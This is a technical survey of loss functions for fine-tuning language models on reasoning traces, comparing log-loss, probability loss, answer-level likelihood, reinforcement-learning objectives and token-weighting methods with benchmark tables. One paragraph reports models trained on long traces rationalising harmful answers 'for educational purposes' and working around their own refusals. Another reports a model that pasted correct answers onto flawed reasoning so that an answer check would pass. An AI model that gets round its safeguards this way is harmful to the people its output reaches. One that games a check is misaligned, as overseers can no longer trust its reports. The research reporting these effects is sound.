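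After one pass, the model was much better at maths, but its gains in programming and science were limited and it had become worse at following instructions. With further training, most scores that had fallen recovered and ended above their starting point. Answers became much longer at first, as the model explored unproductive ideas, then shortened as accuracy recovered. A developer who stopped at the low point would have concluded that log-loss damages the model. The same dip and recovery appeared in Granite-4.1-8B, from a different model family, and with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher.

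This suggests another possible explanation for the rambling models in Yu and colleagues' experiment. Very long answers and low accuracy are typical of an early stage of log-loss training, and the probability loss learns unlikely tokens more slowly, so the models trained with it may still have been at that stage after three passes. It is unclear whether eight passes would have been enough to get them past it.

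Heavy training with log-loss is less likely to overfit than its critics suggest, at least on this data. Doubling the training to sixteen passes left the results stable or slightly better when the learning rate declined as usual. Results fell broadly, including in maths, only when Ren and colleagues also doubled the learning rate and held it constant.

They then kept the training schedule fixed and varied the dataset. Three of the four datasets contain different solutions to the same maths problems, and the fourth contains long traces for the arithmetic game Countdown. All results below are for Qwen3-14B-Base trained with log-loss.

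| Training data | AIME 2024 | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| NuminaMath solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-32B solutions without the exploration | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-32B solutions with the full trace | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Long traces for Countdown | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

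Fine-tuning on NuminaMath lowered every score, and eight passes over the data did not fix this. Replacing its solutions with clean ones of a similar kind reversed the drop but added little on AIME. Nearly all of the gain on AIME came from the exploratory part of the trace. Even traces from Countdown, which involves only arithmetic, helped more on AIME than clean, short solutions to real maths problems. The model evidently learned how to search and check from training with log-loss on traces thousands of tokens long.

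For large models on maths, short training and poor data probably explain most of log-loss's reported weakness. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the probability loss led log-loss by about 14 points on the three Qwen models after one pass over NuminaMath, but by only about 1 point after three passes over medium-length checked traces. The data seems to matter more than the number of passes. Ren and colleagues' 14B model scored 48.0 percent on AIME after a single pass over the long verified traces, compared with 14.0 percent after eight passes over NuminaMath.

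This explanation is incomplete for two reasons. First, the probability loss kept a large lead in Qian and colleagues' experiment even when the model trained on its own correct solutions, although sampling at temperature 1 inflated that lead. Second, small models benefit much less from long traces. Ren and colleagues' 1.7B model gained little or nothing from the same eight passes, and its answers stayed long. The theory of misspecification would roughly predict this for a student too weak to match its teacher, but a lack of background knowledge would also explain it.

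Training on long traces also made the models less safe. Ren and colleagues tested three models on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, and found that all three complied much more often after training on the full maths traces. Compliance rose far less after training on the same solutions without the exploration. The base models often gave a short refusal. After training on full traces, a model would typically begin with a warning, justify answering "for educational purposes" and then supply the harmful details. Such rationalisations appeared in 6.3 percent of responses before training, 31.0 percent after training without the exploration and 67.3 percent after training with it. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles, including its own refusals. None of the maths traces contained a harmful request, and checking their final answers could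 not have revealed the problem.

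## Applying log-loss to the final answer instead of the trace

All the losses discussed so far measure how well a model reproduces a trace, but developers judge the model by its answers. Some researchers therefore apply log-loss to the final answer, training the model to give the correct answer high probability regardless of the reasoning that leads to it.

### The trace as a hidden variable

A model answers problem x by writing some reasoning r and then an answer a. Many different traces can end in the reference answer a\*, so the probability of that answer is a sum over all of them,

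$$p(x)=\sum_r \pi(r,a^*\mid x).$$

This sum is the pass rate, and the log-loss of the answer is −log p(x). Statisticians call r a hidden or latent variable, because the model generates it but the data doesn't include it. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on this objective using only questions and answers.

In the earlier problem with three approaches, the two that lead to the correct answer have probability 0.3 each, so the pass rate is 0.6 and the answer's log-loss is 0.51. If the training solution uses one of these two approaches, the log-loss of that choice is 1.20, and training on it will also shift probability away from the other. The answer's log-loss is the same however the model divides the 0.6 between the two approaches.

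Applying log-loss to the final answer makes fine-tuning much more like the simple classification that the classical arguments are supposed to need. Each problem has one discrete outcome with a checked label, and the loss depends on the same event that developers count when they test the model, a correct final answer. The trace may still be thousands of tokens long, but the loss no longer has a separate term for each token.

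Yet the classical arguments give less reason to choose log-loss when it is applied to the final answer. The correct answer has a true probability of 1, so every loss that falls as the pass rate rises is lowest at a pass rate of 1. Sharpening causes no distortion, because the true distribution is already as sharp as possible. Strict propriety therefore gives no reason to prefer log-loss over the probability loss. The efficiency theorem gives no reason either, because it assumes that the true parameters lie inside the allowed range, and no finite logits give a probability of exactly 1.

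Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, add that the log pass rate is a natural likelihood only if a problem has a single correct answer. Coding problems often don't meet this condition, because many different programs can pass the same tests. A developer could redefine the outcome as "accepted" or "rejected", but that leaves only two outcomes, and the theorem that the logarithm is the only proper local score requires at least three.

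### The lower bound that leads back to traces

There are far too many traces to add up, but the gradient of log p(x) has a convenient form:

$$\nabla\log p(x)=\sum_r \frac{\pi(r,a^*\mid x)}{p(x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(r,a^*\mid x).$$

The fraction is the probability that the model writes trace r, given that it writes a correct trace. So the log-loss gradient for the answer is the ordinary log-loss gradient for traces, averaged over the correct traces the model writes. Sampling from the model gives an estimate of this average.

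What if the traces come from somewhere else? Let q be any distribution over traces. Multiplying and dividing by q(r) inside the sum, and then using the concavity of the logarithm (Jensen's inequality), gives

$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;\sum_r q(r)\log\pi(r,a^*\mid x)+H(q).$$

The first term on the right is minus the average log-loss on traces from q, and the entropy H(q) doesn't depend on the model. Fine-tuning on correct traces from any source therefore minimises an upper bound on the answer's log-loss. The two sides differ by the KL divergence from q to the model's own distribution of correct traces.

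The log-loss of the final answer can be far lower than that of the trace. Suppose the base model solves the apple problem in 90 percent of attempts. The answer's log-loss is then 0.11, while the log-loss of the teacher's solution is 10.4, nearly all of it from three unlikely tokens.

### When fine-tuning is a step of expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation, or EM, is a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) applies it to chains of thought by alternating two steps:

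- **E-step.** Sample traces from the current model and keep those that end in the correct answer. This makes q equal to the model's own distribution of correct traces, so the gap is zero.
- **M-step.** Train the model on those traces with log-loss, which raises the lower bound.

The bound equals log p(x) at the start and never exceeds it afterwards, so raising the bound raises log p(x) by at least as much. With many problems, this holds for the total of log p(x) over all of them. Xu (2025), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, proves a corresponding guarantee for the average reward, but the guarantee requires an exact E-step, which a finite sample only approximates.

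Rejection sampling from the model itself is therefore a sound way to minimise the answer's log-loss, if the developer keeps drawing new traces. Phan and colleagues found that a model trained with STaR, which takes many training steps on each fixed set of traces, nearly memorised them. On 19 of 27 reasoning tasks, the log-loss of an entire training trace fell below 0.01, so the next round of sampling would mostly reproduce the same text.

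With a teacher's traces, the gap is positive from the start, so the guarantee no longer holds. The model can get better at reproducing the teacher's text while solving fewer problems, as Qwen3-14B-Base did after training on NuminaMath. In the apple example, the pass rate could fall by a factor of about 30,000 without violating the bound. But a teacher can demonstrate approaches that the student would never sample, which EM on the student's own traces cannot do.

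Phan and colleagues compared the two kinds of data on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They trained only a prompt for the language model PaLM 2 and kept the model's own parameters fixed. Their method, TRICE, stores one correct trace per question and replaces it whenever a new sample is also correct.

| Training on GSM8K | Accuracy | Accuracy by majority vote of 40 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human-written solutions, log-loss on the trace | 58.6 | 73.8 |
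| STaR | 53.5 | 60.1 |
| TRICE | 74.7 | 82.3 |
| Fresh rejection sampling | 77.9 | 87.0 |

Both methods that kept sampling new traces beat training on the human-written solutions by at least 16 points on single answers. Phan and colleagues suggest that log-loss on written solutions may favour style over substance, because an argument's phrasing takes far more bits to describe than the argument itself. The experiment covers only one model and a light form of tuning, but the explanation agrees with the apple example.

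### Curated data as reinforcement learning

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, derive a related bound on the pass rate itself. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* builds on their result. They rewrite the model's pass rate as an average over traces from the source T, weighting each correct trace by the ratio u = π/T, and then use the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u. If s is the source's pass rate and Δ is the average of log T − log π over its correct traces, the result is

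$$p(x)\;\ge\;s\,(1-\Delta).$$

When the model is its own source, Δ starts at zero and the bound is exact. The bound loosens as training moves the model away from the source. For a teacher with a pass rate of 0.8, the bound is 0.4 at Δ = 0.5 and is no longer useful once Δ reaches 1. Long traces easily reach that point, because an average difference of 0.001 per token adds up to 6 over 6,000 tokens. The bound is therefore a very weak justification for copying long teacher traces.

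Qin and Springenberg illustrate the drawback with two levers. The right one always wins and the left one wins half the time. If a source pulls both equally often and a filter keeps only the winning pulls, the data contains twice as many right pulls as left ones. A model fitted to this data with log-loss pulls the right lever two-thirds of the time and wins about 83% of the time. One round on fixed data therefore improves on the source, which wins 75% of the time, but falls short of the best policy, which always pulls right and wins every time. Repeatedly sampling from the latest model, filtering and refitting raises the win rate to 90%, then 94%, and eventually toward 100%.

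Qin and Springenberg multiply each correct trace's log-loss by q/T, where q is the trace's probability under a delayed copy of the model in training and T is its probability under the teacher, and they cap the weights. They lacked the teacher's probabilities and used the base model's instead, so the weights mainly favour traces that have become more likely during training. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned this way on 1,000 curated traces, scored 66.7 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 56.7 percent for ordinary log-loss on the same data. This was the largest gain, and it amounts to three more of the 30 problems solved. The scores on a graduate-level science test were 64.1 and 60.6 percent, and those on MATH-500 were almost equal.

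### Functions of the pass rate

Reinforcement learning drops the teacher altogether and rewards the model's own correct traces. Davis and Recht show that several popular methods differ mainly in which increasing function h of the pass rate they maximise, averaged over problems:

- **REINFORCE**, the basic method, maximises the pass rate p.
- **Rejection sampling**, with the gradient averaged over each problem's correct traces, approximately maximises log p.
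- **GRPO**, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of samples, approximately maximises the arcsine of √p.

By the chain rule, each problem's gradient is h′(p)∇p. Pass rates of 0.9 and 0.01 show how much the choice of h matters. The last two columns multiply each weight h′(p) by p(1 − p) to give the derivative with respect to the problem's own logit, log(p/(1 − p)).

| Objective | Weight h′(p) | Weight at 0.9 | Weight at 0.01 | Pull at 0.9 | Pull at 0.01 |
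|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| arcsin √p (rescaled) | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 3.3 | 10.1 | 0.30 | 0.099 |
| log p | 1/p | 1.1 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

With p as the objective, the easy problem gets nine times the pull of the hard one, while with log p the hard problem gets ten times the pull of the easy one. These pulls match those for single tokens under the probability loss and log-loss, because the calculation is the same.

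The routine choice of how to weight traces in a dataset has the same effect. If a model attempts each problem 100 times, it will produce about 90 correct traces for the easy problem and one for the hard problem. Training on all 91 traces with log-loss initially follows the gradient of the average pass rate. If each problem gets equal total weight instead, training approximately follows the gradient of the average log pass rate.

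Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other function of p to p itself. With a single problem, the same model maximizes every increasing function of p, and this also holds with many problems if the model is flexible enough to solve every one. Many tests also measure average accuracy. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 on the easy problem increases that average five times as much as raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 on the hard one, although log p rises by only 0.05 in the first case and by 0.69 in the second. Any advantage of the logarithm must therefore come from how training proceeds, or from a developer's interest in more than one attempt at each problem.

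### Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, make the case for the logarithm on both grounds. The probability that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The standard series for the logarithm gives

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},$$

and differentiating each term gives

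$$\nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k .$$

If p is the pass rate, the gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹∇p. Dividing by k and summing over all k gives a geometric series that adds up to ∇p/p, which is the gradient of log p. Maximising the log pass rate therefore follows the gradients of pass@k for every k, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term, the gradient of pass@1.

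Their method, MaxRL, changes one number in REINFORCE. Suppose the model writes N traces for a problem and K are correct. REINFORCE adds up the log-probability gradients of the correct traces and divides by N, whereas MaxRL divides by K and skips the problem if K is zero. Whenever K is at least 1, the average over correct traces has the expected value ∇log p. That happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so the expected update is

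$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla p,$$

which is exactly the series cut off after N terms. For the hard problem with a pass rate of 0.01, the weight is 14.9 with 16 traces and 72.4 with 128, approaching 100 as N grows. In REINFORCE, extra samples only reduce noise. In MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to log p. (In practice, Tajwar and colleagues also subtract the average gradient of all N traces to reduce noise, which makes wrong traces less likely.)

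The first test of MaxRL was on ImageNet, a photograph-classification task where ordinary log-loss is available for comparison. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched log-loss, while REINFORCE barely improved from its low initial accuracy.

The MaxRL maze experiment used a small transformer and a million different mazes, with 4 to 128 attempts per maze. MaxRL did better with 4 attempts than RLOO, a lower-noise version of REINFORCE, did with 128. It needed 16 to beat GRPO with 128. These rankings held for every number of test attempts.

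When data was scarce, training with the logarithm (MaxRL) was slower at first. Tajwar and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model for up to 50 passes over GSM8K. RLOO and GRPO reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes, and MaxRL overtook them at about 30. Only MaxRL consistently raised pass@k above that of the starting model.

The experiments on larger models used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, trained for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 maths problems with 16 traces per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's single-attempt accuracy. Its pass@k was higher than that of both GRPO and the base model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect checker to pick out the correct answer, GRPO needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same success rate.

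These results partly address Davis and Recht's doubt, because different functions of the pass rate did lead to different models. But the large savings depend on having a checker at test time, and the language models were small. The experiments support using log p rather than p for answers. They compared MaxRL with other reinforcement-learning methods, so how it compares with log-loss on good teacher traces remains open.

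### With only a few samples

An objective closer to log p isn't necessarily better when the number of samples is limited. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies a family of objectives with weight p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives p and γ = 1 gives log p. This is the power family that Li and colleagues applied to tokens, with a = 1 − γ, but Zheng applies it to answers and allows γ above 1.

For each γ, Zheng derives an update that is unbiased for a version of the objective suited to N samples. If one trace in 16 is correct, the update multiplies that trace's gradient by 0.06 for γ = 0, by 0.28 for γ = 0.5, by 1 for γ = 1 and by 8.5 for γ = 2. Large multipliers help with hard problems, but they also amplify the noise from a single trace. Zheng shows that the best γ depends on the test measure, on how readily each problem responds to training and on this noise, so log p is not always the best choice. The argument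 is theoretical, and developers would still have to find the right γ for a given model.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to graded rewards, such as a program's speed. For rewards between 0 and 1, the method maximises the log-probability of exceeding a threshold, averaged over all thresholds. At each threshold, the samples that exceed it share the credit equally, so three samples with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 receive weights of 0.07, 0.22 and 0.72. With right-or-wrong rewards, the method reduces to MaxRL. On a code-optimisation task, the best of 1,024 samples ran 7.7 times faster than the original program, while models trained with GRPO and RLOO ended up copying their input.

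### Dropping the logarithm for tokens and restoring it for answers

Wu and colleagues blame poor generalisation on the factor 1/π in the gradient of log-loss, where π is the probability of one particular text, and remove the factor with Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Tajwar and colleagues add the factor 1/p, where p is the probability that the model's text ends in the correct answer, and report better generalisation. Both can be right because π and p are probabilities of different events. A text may have a low π only because of its wording, but a low p means that the model usually fails.

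A single token choice shows the difference. Let the model choose token i with probability pᵢ and then reach the correct answer with probability sᵢ. The pass rate is p = Σ pᵢsᵢ, and differentiating its logarithm with respect to the token's logit gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_i}=p_i\left(\frac{s_i}{p}-1\right).$$

The table applies this to three unlikely tokens and compares the result with training on a teacher's trace that contains the same token.

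| Unlikely token | Trace, log-loss | Trace, probability loss | Answer, log-loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wording (probability 0.02) that doesn't affect the answer | +0.98 | +0.020 | 0 |
| Decisive step (0.01), the only route to the answer | +0.99 | +0.010 | +0.99 |
| False step (0.01) that halves the chance of success | +0.99 | +0.010 | −0.005 |

Log-loss on the trace greatly raises the probability of all three tokens, while the probability loss hardly raises any of them. Log-loss on the answer raises only the probability of the decisive step, and that of the false step falls slowly because the model rarely writes it. The logarithm is thus harmful when it amplifies unlikely tokens in unchecked text, but useful for amplifying rare successes that a checker has confirmed.

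### What answer-level training cannot do

The table shows average pulls, and estimating them takes many samples. At a pass rate of 0.01, a model needs an average of 100 attempts to produce one correct trace, or a million generated tokens if each attempt has 10,000. With 16 attempts, it produces no correct trace 85 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on existing traces doesn't require this sampling.

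If the pass rate is practically zero, the samples contain no correct answers to learn from. The ideal weight 1/p grows without limit as p approaches zero, but MaxRL's weight cannot exceed the number of samples. Davis and Recht stress that no version of reinforcement learning can avoid this problem if neither the model nor the developer can supply correct answers. No base model had a single exact match on the letter puzzles, so rewarding correct answers would probably have taught the models nothing. Tajwar and colleagues first trained the maze model briefly on solved examples to give it a pass rate above zero.

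The logarithm also makes wrong reference answers more damaging. Label noise is rarer in final answers than in traces, but it still occurs. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 99 percent of the time, but the reference answer is a mistake that the model makes in the other 1 percent. The measured pass rate is then 0.01, as it would be for a hard problem, so log p gives the problem a weight of 100 and trains the model towards the mistake.

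The objective also doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from luck. If a model finds a valid solution to a hard problem once in a thousand attempts and guesses the answer correctly once in a hundred, ten of every eleven correct traces are guesses, and log p multiplies their influence by 91. Traces with flawed steps but correct answers are common on hard problems, and this objective rewards them in full. Phan and colleagues saw some correct answers with wrong reasoning, though they didn't formally evaluate the quality of the reasoning. Performance still improved on most tasks.

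They did see an extreme case when they trained a second model to write traces after being shown the correct answer. It learned to reason almost exactly as the original model did, mistakes included, and then paste in the correct answer, so a check of the final answer would have accepted every such trace. In one run, the KL divergence between the two models was 0.61 for the reasoning and 42.5 for the final answer.

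Many tasks have no automatic check. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) starts from the same answer-level likelihood but replaces the check with a critic. The critic is trained to distinguish the model's answers from an expert's, while the model is trained to produce answers that the critic mistakes for the expert's. On a version of Countdown, this method scored 13.7 points higher than the best other method without a checker, and nearly matched reinforcement learning with one. It also improved poetry writing, as judged by another language model. However, because the critic is itself a model in training, its judgments are less reliable than a comparison with a known answer.

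## Losses that decide token by token how far to trust the data

Log-loss on the final answer raises the probability of decisive steps but not of quirks of wording. However, it needs many sampled attempts at every problem. Several groups have tried to use less compute by training on a fixed set of traces and deciding, for each token, how strongly the model should copy it.

The difficulty is that a token can be unlikely for three different reasons. In the apple problem, "13" has a probability of 0.01 because it is wrong. "Altogether" has a probability of 0.02 because other openings would work as well. The third reason is that the model has not yet learned the token. Suppose a weaker model gives 13 as the product of 3 and 4 with probability 0.98, and 12 with probability 0.01. If its training trace correctly has "12", no other token in the trace is more worth copying.

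A loss that depends only on p treats the false "13" and the correct "12" the same way, since both have a probability of 0.01. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Different causes produce the same observation, so telling them apart requires observing something else. In their survey, Yu, Guo and colleagues criticize methods that rely on probability or loss alone for the same reason.

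### Every token loss as log-loss towards a target

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, offer a way to compare these methods. Ordinary log-loss trains the model towards a target that puts all the probability on the observed token. If a developer replaces that target with some other distribution Q, the loss at one position is −Σ Qₖ log pₖ, and its gradient on the logit of token k is pₖ − Qₖ. The relation also works backwards. Any differentiable token loss with logit gradient gₖ produces the same update as log-loss towards the target

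$$Q_k = p_k - g_k .$$

For the probability loss, the gradient is −p(1 − p) on the observed token's logit and p·pₖ on every other logit, where p is the observed token's probability. Subtracting gives

$$Q_{\text{observed}} = 2p-p^2,\qquad Q_k=(1-p)\,p_k\ \text{ for the rest.}$$

At p = 0.05, the target for the observed token is 0.0975, against 1 under ordinary log-loss. Every other token keeps 95 percent of its present probability. Xie and colleagues write such targets as a mixture,

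$$Q=\gamma\,\delta+(1-\gamma)\,\tilde\pi,$$

where δ puts everything on the observed token, γ is the trust placed in that token, and π̃ says where the remaining probability should go. The probability loss has γ = p, with the model's own current predictions as π̃. The power family has γ = pᵃ, and a cut-off sets γ to 1 above some probability and 0 below it.

The target is an exact rewriting of the gradient and moves whenever the model does, so Xie and colleagues go too far in considering it more fundamental than the loss. If a model reached its target of 0.0975, the target would move to 0.19, and then to 0.34, 0.56, 0.81 and 0.96 as the model reached each one. The target also depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the probability loss by ten changes little under AdamW, yet it raises the target at p = 0.05 from 0.0975 to 0.525. Some losses have no proper target. For GEM, the diversity-preserving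 loss of Li, Chen and colleagues, Q can be negative for a strong rival token. The framework is still useful because it separates how far to trust a token from what to put in its place.

### Correcting the target and keeping the logarithm

Suppose a developer knew how often each label was wrong. In the earlier example of the three-token blank, an error replaces the correct token with C in one case out of ten, so the training data contains A, B and C in the proportions 0.63, 0.18 and 0.19. An A or a B in the data is always right. Of the 0.19 that are C, 0.10 are right, and in the rest the correct token was A (0.07) or B (0.02). So whenever the data has C, the right target is 0.07/0.19 = 0.37 for A, 0.02/0.19 = 0.11 for B and 0.10/0.19 = 0.53 for C.

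Averaged over the data, the target for A is then 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.70. The averages for B and C are 0.20 and 0.10, which recovers the clean distribution. Log-loss is linear in its target, so the expected loss equals the log-loss against this average target. Because log-loss is also strictly proper, only predicting that average minimizes it. Training with the probability loss on the same data would end with all the probability on A.

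So wrong labels are a reason to change the target, not to give up the logarithm. (The same correction works with any strictly proper loss, such as the Brier score, so it doesn't single out log-loss either.)

Arbitrary wording needs no such correction when data is plentiful, but with only one solution per problem, a softer target can still help by reducing the influence of that solution's phrasing. If γ is the same for every token and the base model already has the true probabilities, the average target equals those probabilities. If γ rises with the token's probability, the average target is sharper than the true distribution, so the model becomes overconfident, as it does under the probability loss.

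In practice nobody knows how often each token is wrong, and the methods differ mainly in what they use to guess.

### Probability alone, and probability with entropy

Two papers at ICML 2026 look only for a better compromise between log-loss and the probability loss. Spectrum-adaptive fine-tuning, from *Navigating the Pareto Frontier of Alignment*, interpolates between the two because log-loss pushes too hard on unlikely tokens and Dynamic Fine-Tuning almost ignores them. The bounded log-likelihood loss of *Don't Force the Fit* limits the gradient from unlikely tokens and otherwise changes training little. In target form, each loss corresponds to a different curve γ(p) between p and 1. Both papers report better reasoning than standard training, and a compromise may well be safer than either extreme. But the first paper's lay summary also says its method uses the model's confidence to filter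 out erroneous data while keeping a strong signal for difficult, correct steps, which no such curve can do if confidence means the probability of the observed token.

Klypa and Cherednichenko use a curve with a different shape, which reduces the weight of both very likely and very unlikely tokens. A method called TALR, which Yu, Guo and colleagues describe, adjusts the curve to the data instead. If ℓᵢ is the log-loss of token i, its weight is

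$$w_i=\frac{e^{-\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\ell_j/\tau}},$$

where τ is the median loss in the batch. Since ℓ = −log p, the numerator is p to the power 1/τ. In a batch like the apple solution, the median loss is about 0.08, so the exponent is about 13 and even the "12" at 0.40 gets practically no weight. If the typical token had a probability of 0.01, as in the letter puzzles, the exponent would be about 0.2 and the weights would be close to those of log-loss. The rule thus follows the model-capability continuum automatically, though it overshoots badly at the strong end.

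Entropy adds real information, because it measures how widely the model's probability is spread before anyone looks at the observed token. At the start of the apple solution, many openings share the probability and entropy is high. After "3 × 4 =", nearly all of it is on one number and entropy is low. In the version that Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested, Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning multiplies each token's log-loss by

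$$\frac{H_{20}}{\log 20},$$

where H₂₀ is the entropy over the twenty likeliest tokens. If the model gives 12 a probability of 0.98 and two other numbers 0.01 each, the factor is 0.04. If about twenty openings are equally likely, it is close to 1. The method therefore suppresses the false "13" and copies "Altogether" at nearly full strength.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, do nearly the reverse. They drop from the log-loss the tokens with the highest entropy and those where the model has moved furthest from a reference copy. On the dropped positions they reward entropy and penalise further movement. The model and its reference are identical at the start of training, so entropy alone decides which tokens are dropped, and "Altogether" is dropped while "13" is kept. If training then made "13" much more probable, it might be dropped for having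 moved too far from the reference.

Other methods contradict each other in the same way. RankTuner, according to the survey, gives more weight to unlikely tokens at low-entropy positions, the same tokens that Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning suppresses. Which choice is sensible depends on whether the mistake is in the model or in the data. Entropy can separate both kinds of mistake from arbitrary wording, but not from each other, because a confident model has low entropy in either case.

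Wang, Gu and colleagues use entropy more cautiously, to decide where to preserve variety and not which labels to believe. They keep log-loss at full strength and add a penalty for departing from a slowly updated copy of the model, run at a raised temperature. The temperature raises the copy's entropy H by

$$\Delta = \frac{0.5}{1+e^{-2(H-1.2)}}.$$

That is about 0.05 at the product in the apple problem and 0.49 where twenty openings are equally likely.

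### A frozen copy of the model

A developer can also limit the damage from misplaced trust by keeping the model near its starting point. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, adds a penalty to DFT:

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{DFT}}+\lambda\,D(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),\qquad \lambda=0.05 .$$

The penalty grows without limit as the model's probability for a token approaches zero, if the base model gives that token a nonzero probability. On the clean three-token blank, starting from the true probabilities, full minimisation ends at about 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 instead of 1, 0 and 0. The alternatives keep some probability, but the model is still far too confident.

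The anchor helped most in medicine, where DFT drifted far from the base model. LLaMA-2-7B averaged 31.4 percent on three multiple-choice tests before training. After training on 10,000 examples, it averaged 33.4 percent with log-loss, 31.0 with anchored log-loss, 29.2 with DFT and 42.0 with anchored DFT. With 100,000 examples, anchored DFT's lead over DFT shrank from 13 points to 2. On maths, the anchor changed DFT's average by between −0.5 and +4.5 points, depending on the size of the dataset. In a later comparison by another group (described below), the anchor raised DFT's score by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and lowered it by 2.5 on the 7B model.

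Companies have already taken up the method. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using it on a model of 744 billion parameters, with an anchor weight of 0.1. The penalty there looks only at the observed token. If b is the token's probability under the base model and p its current one, the penalty is b/p − 1 − log(b/p). This apparently small change could matter a great deal for unlikely tokens. Considered alone, a token stops rising where

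$$p = 0.1\,\Big(1-\frac{b}{p}\Big).$$

For b = 0.01, that happens at p = 0.011. Any token whose probability starts below 0.025 gets stuck in this way, unless training on other tokens also raises its probability. Under the original penalty, which compares whole distributions, the same token's probability would keep rising slowly. The observed-token version may suit a developer who wants to change a strong model as little as possible, but it's a poor way to teach new steps.

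*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026), also from ICLR, restricts speed instead of distance. It borrows a rule from reinforcement learning. If ρ is the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability under a recent copy of the model, the loss is

$$-\min\big(\rho,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big),$$

where clip confines ρ to the stated range. At ρ = 1 the gradient equals that of log-loss. Once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, it is zero until the copy is refreshed. With ε = 0.2, "13" could rise from 0.010 to 0.012 before the brake applied, and so could an equally unlikely correct step. Zhu and colleagues report that the method matches ordinary fine-tuning on the trained domain, does better outside it, and avoids a collapse in entropy during long training.

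Neither method estimates whether a label is right, and *LP-SFT* doesn't try to either, since it keeps full log-loss on every observed token.

### A second opinion from a teacher

Xie and colleagues bring in a second model. Their method, TARGET-SFT, keeps γ = p but replaces the model's own predictions in the rest of the target with a blend:

$$Q=p\,\delta+(1-p)\,\tilde\pi,\qquad \tilde\pi\;\propto\;\pi_\theta^{\,1-\eta}\;\pi_{\text{teacher}}^{\,\eta},$$

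where η between 0 and 1 sets the teacher's influence. The teacher is usually the instruction-tuned version of the same base model. It doesn't write the solutions. It only assigns probabilities to the tokens in them.

The table shows how strongly different methods raise the probability of the three kinds of unlikely token on the first step. All rows use η = 0.5. In the first two rows, the teacher's probabilities match the model's. In the last row, the teacher gives the token 12 a probability of 0.98.

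| Unlikely token | Log-loss | Probability loss | Entropy weighting | High-entropy mask | TARGET-SFT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| False "13", model favours 12 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| "Altogether", many good openings | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Correct "12", model favours 13 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.47 |

Only the teacher distinguishes the first row from the last, and only if it has learned the multiplication table. A teacher that has learned the same error as the student would add no information.

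To see which tokens the teacher identifies in real data, Xie and colleagues marked the tokens in three NuminaMath solutions, which contained 1,862 tokens in total. For 37 tokens, the student's probability was low and the teacher's was high. Both probabilities were low for another 178, often words such as "First", "Thus" and "So". Three solutions are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the earlier estimate that most unlikely tokens in maths solutions are not errors.

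One of the three solutions also contains a kind of false step that no measure of surprise is sure to catch. The solution has to count back from day 250 of one year to day 150 of the year before. It gives the gap as 100 days, which omits a whole year, and then gives the remainder of 100 divided by 7 as 3 instead of 2. The two mistakes cancel because the true gap is 465 days, which does leave a remainder of 3.

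The method had the highest average in all ten combinations of model and dataset that Xie and colleagues tested, six of which are in the table. "Distillation" means log-loss against a fixed mixture of the teacher's probabilities and the observed token.

| Data and model | Before | Log-loss | Probability loss | Distillation | TARGET-SFT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NuminaMath, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.9 | 16.7 | 32.9 | 30.8 | 38.1 |
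| NuminaMath, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 15.8 | 23.9 | 37.3 | 25.8 | 39.5 |
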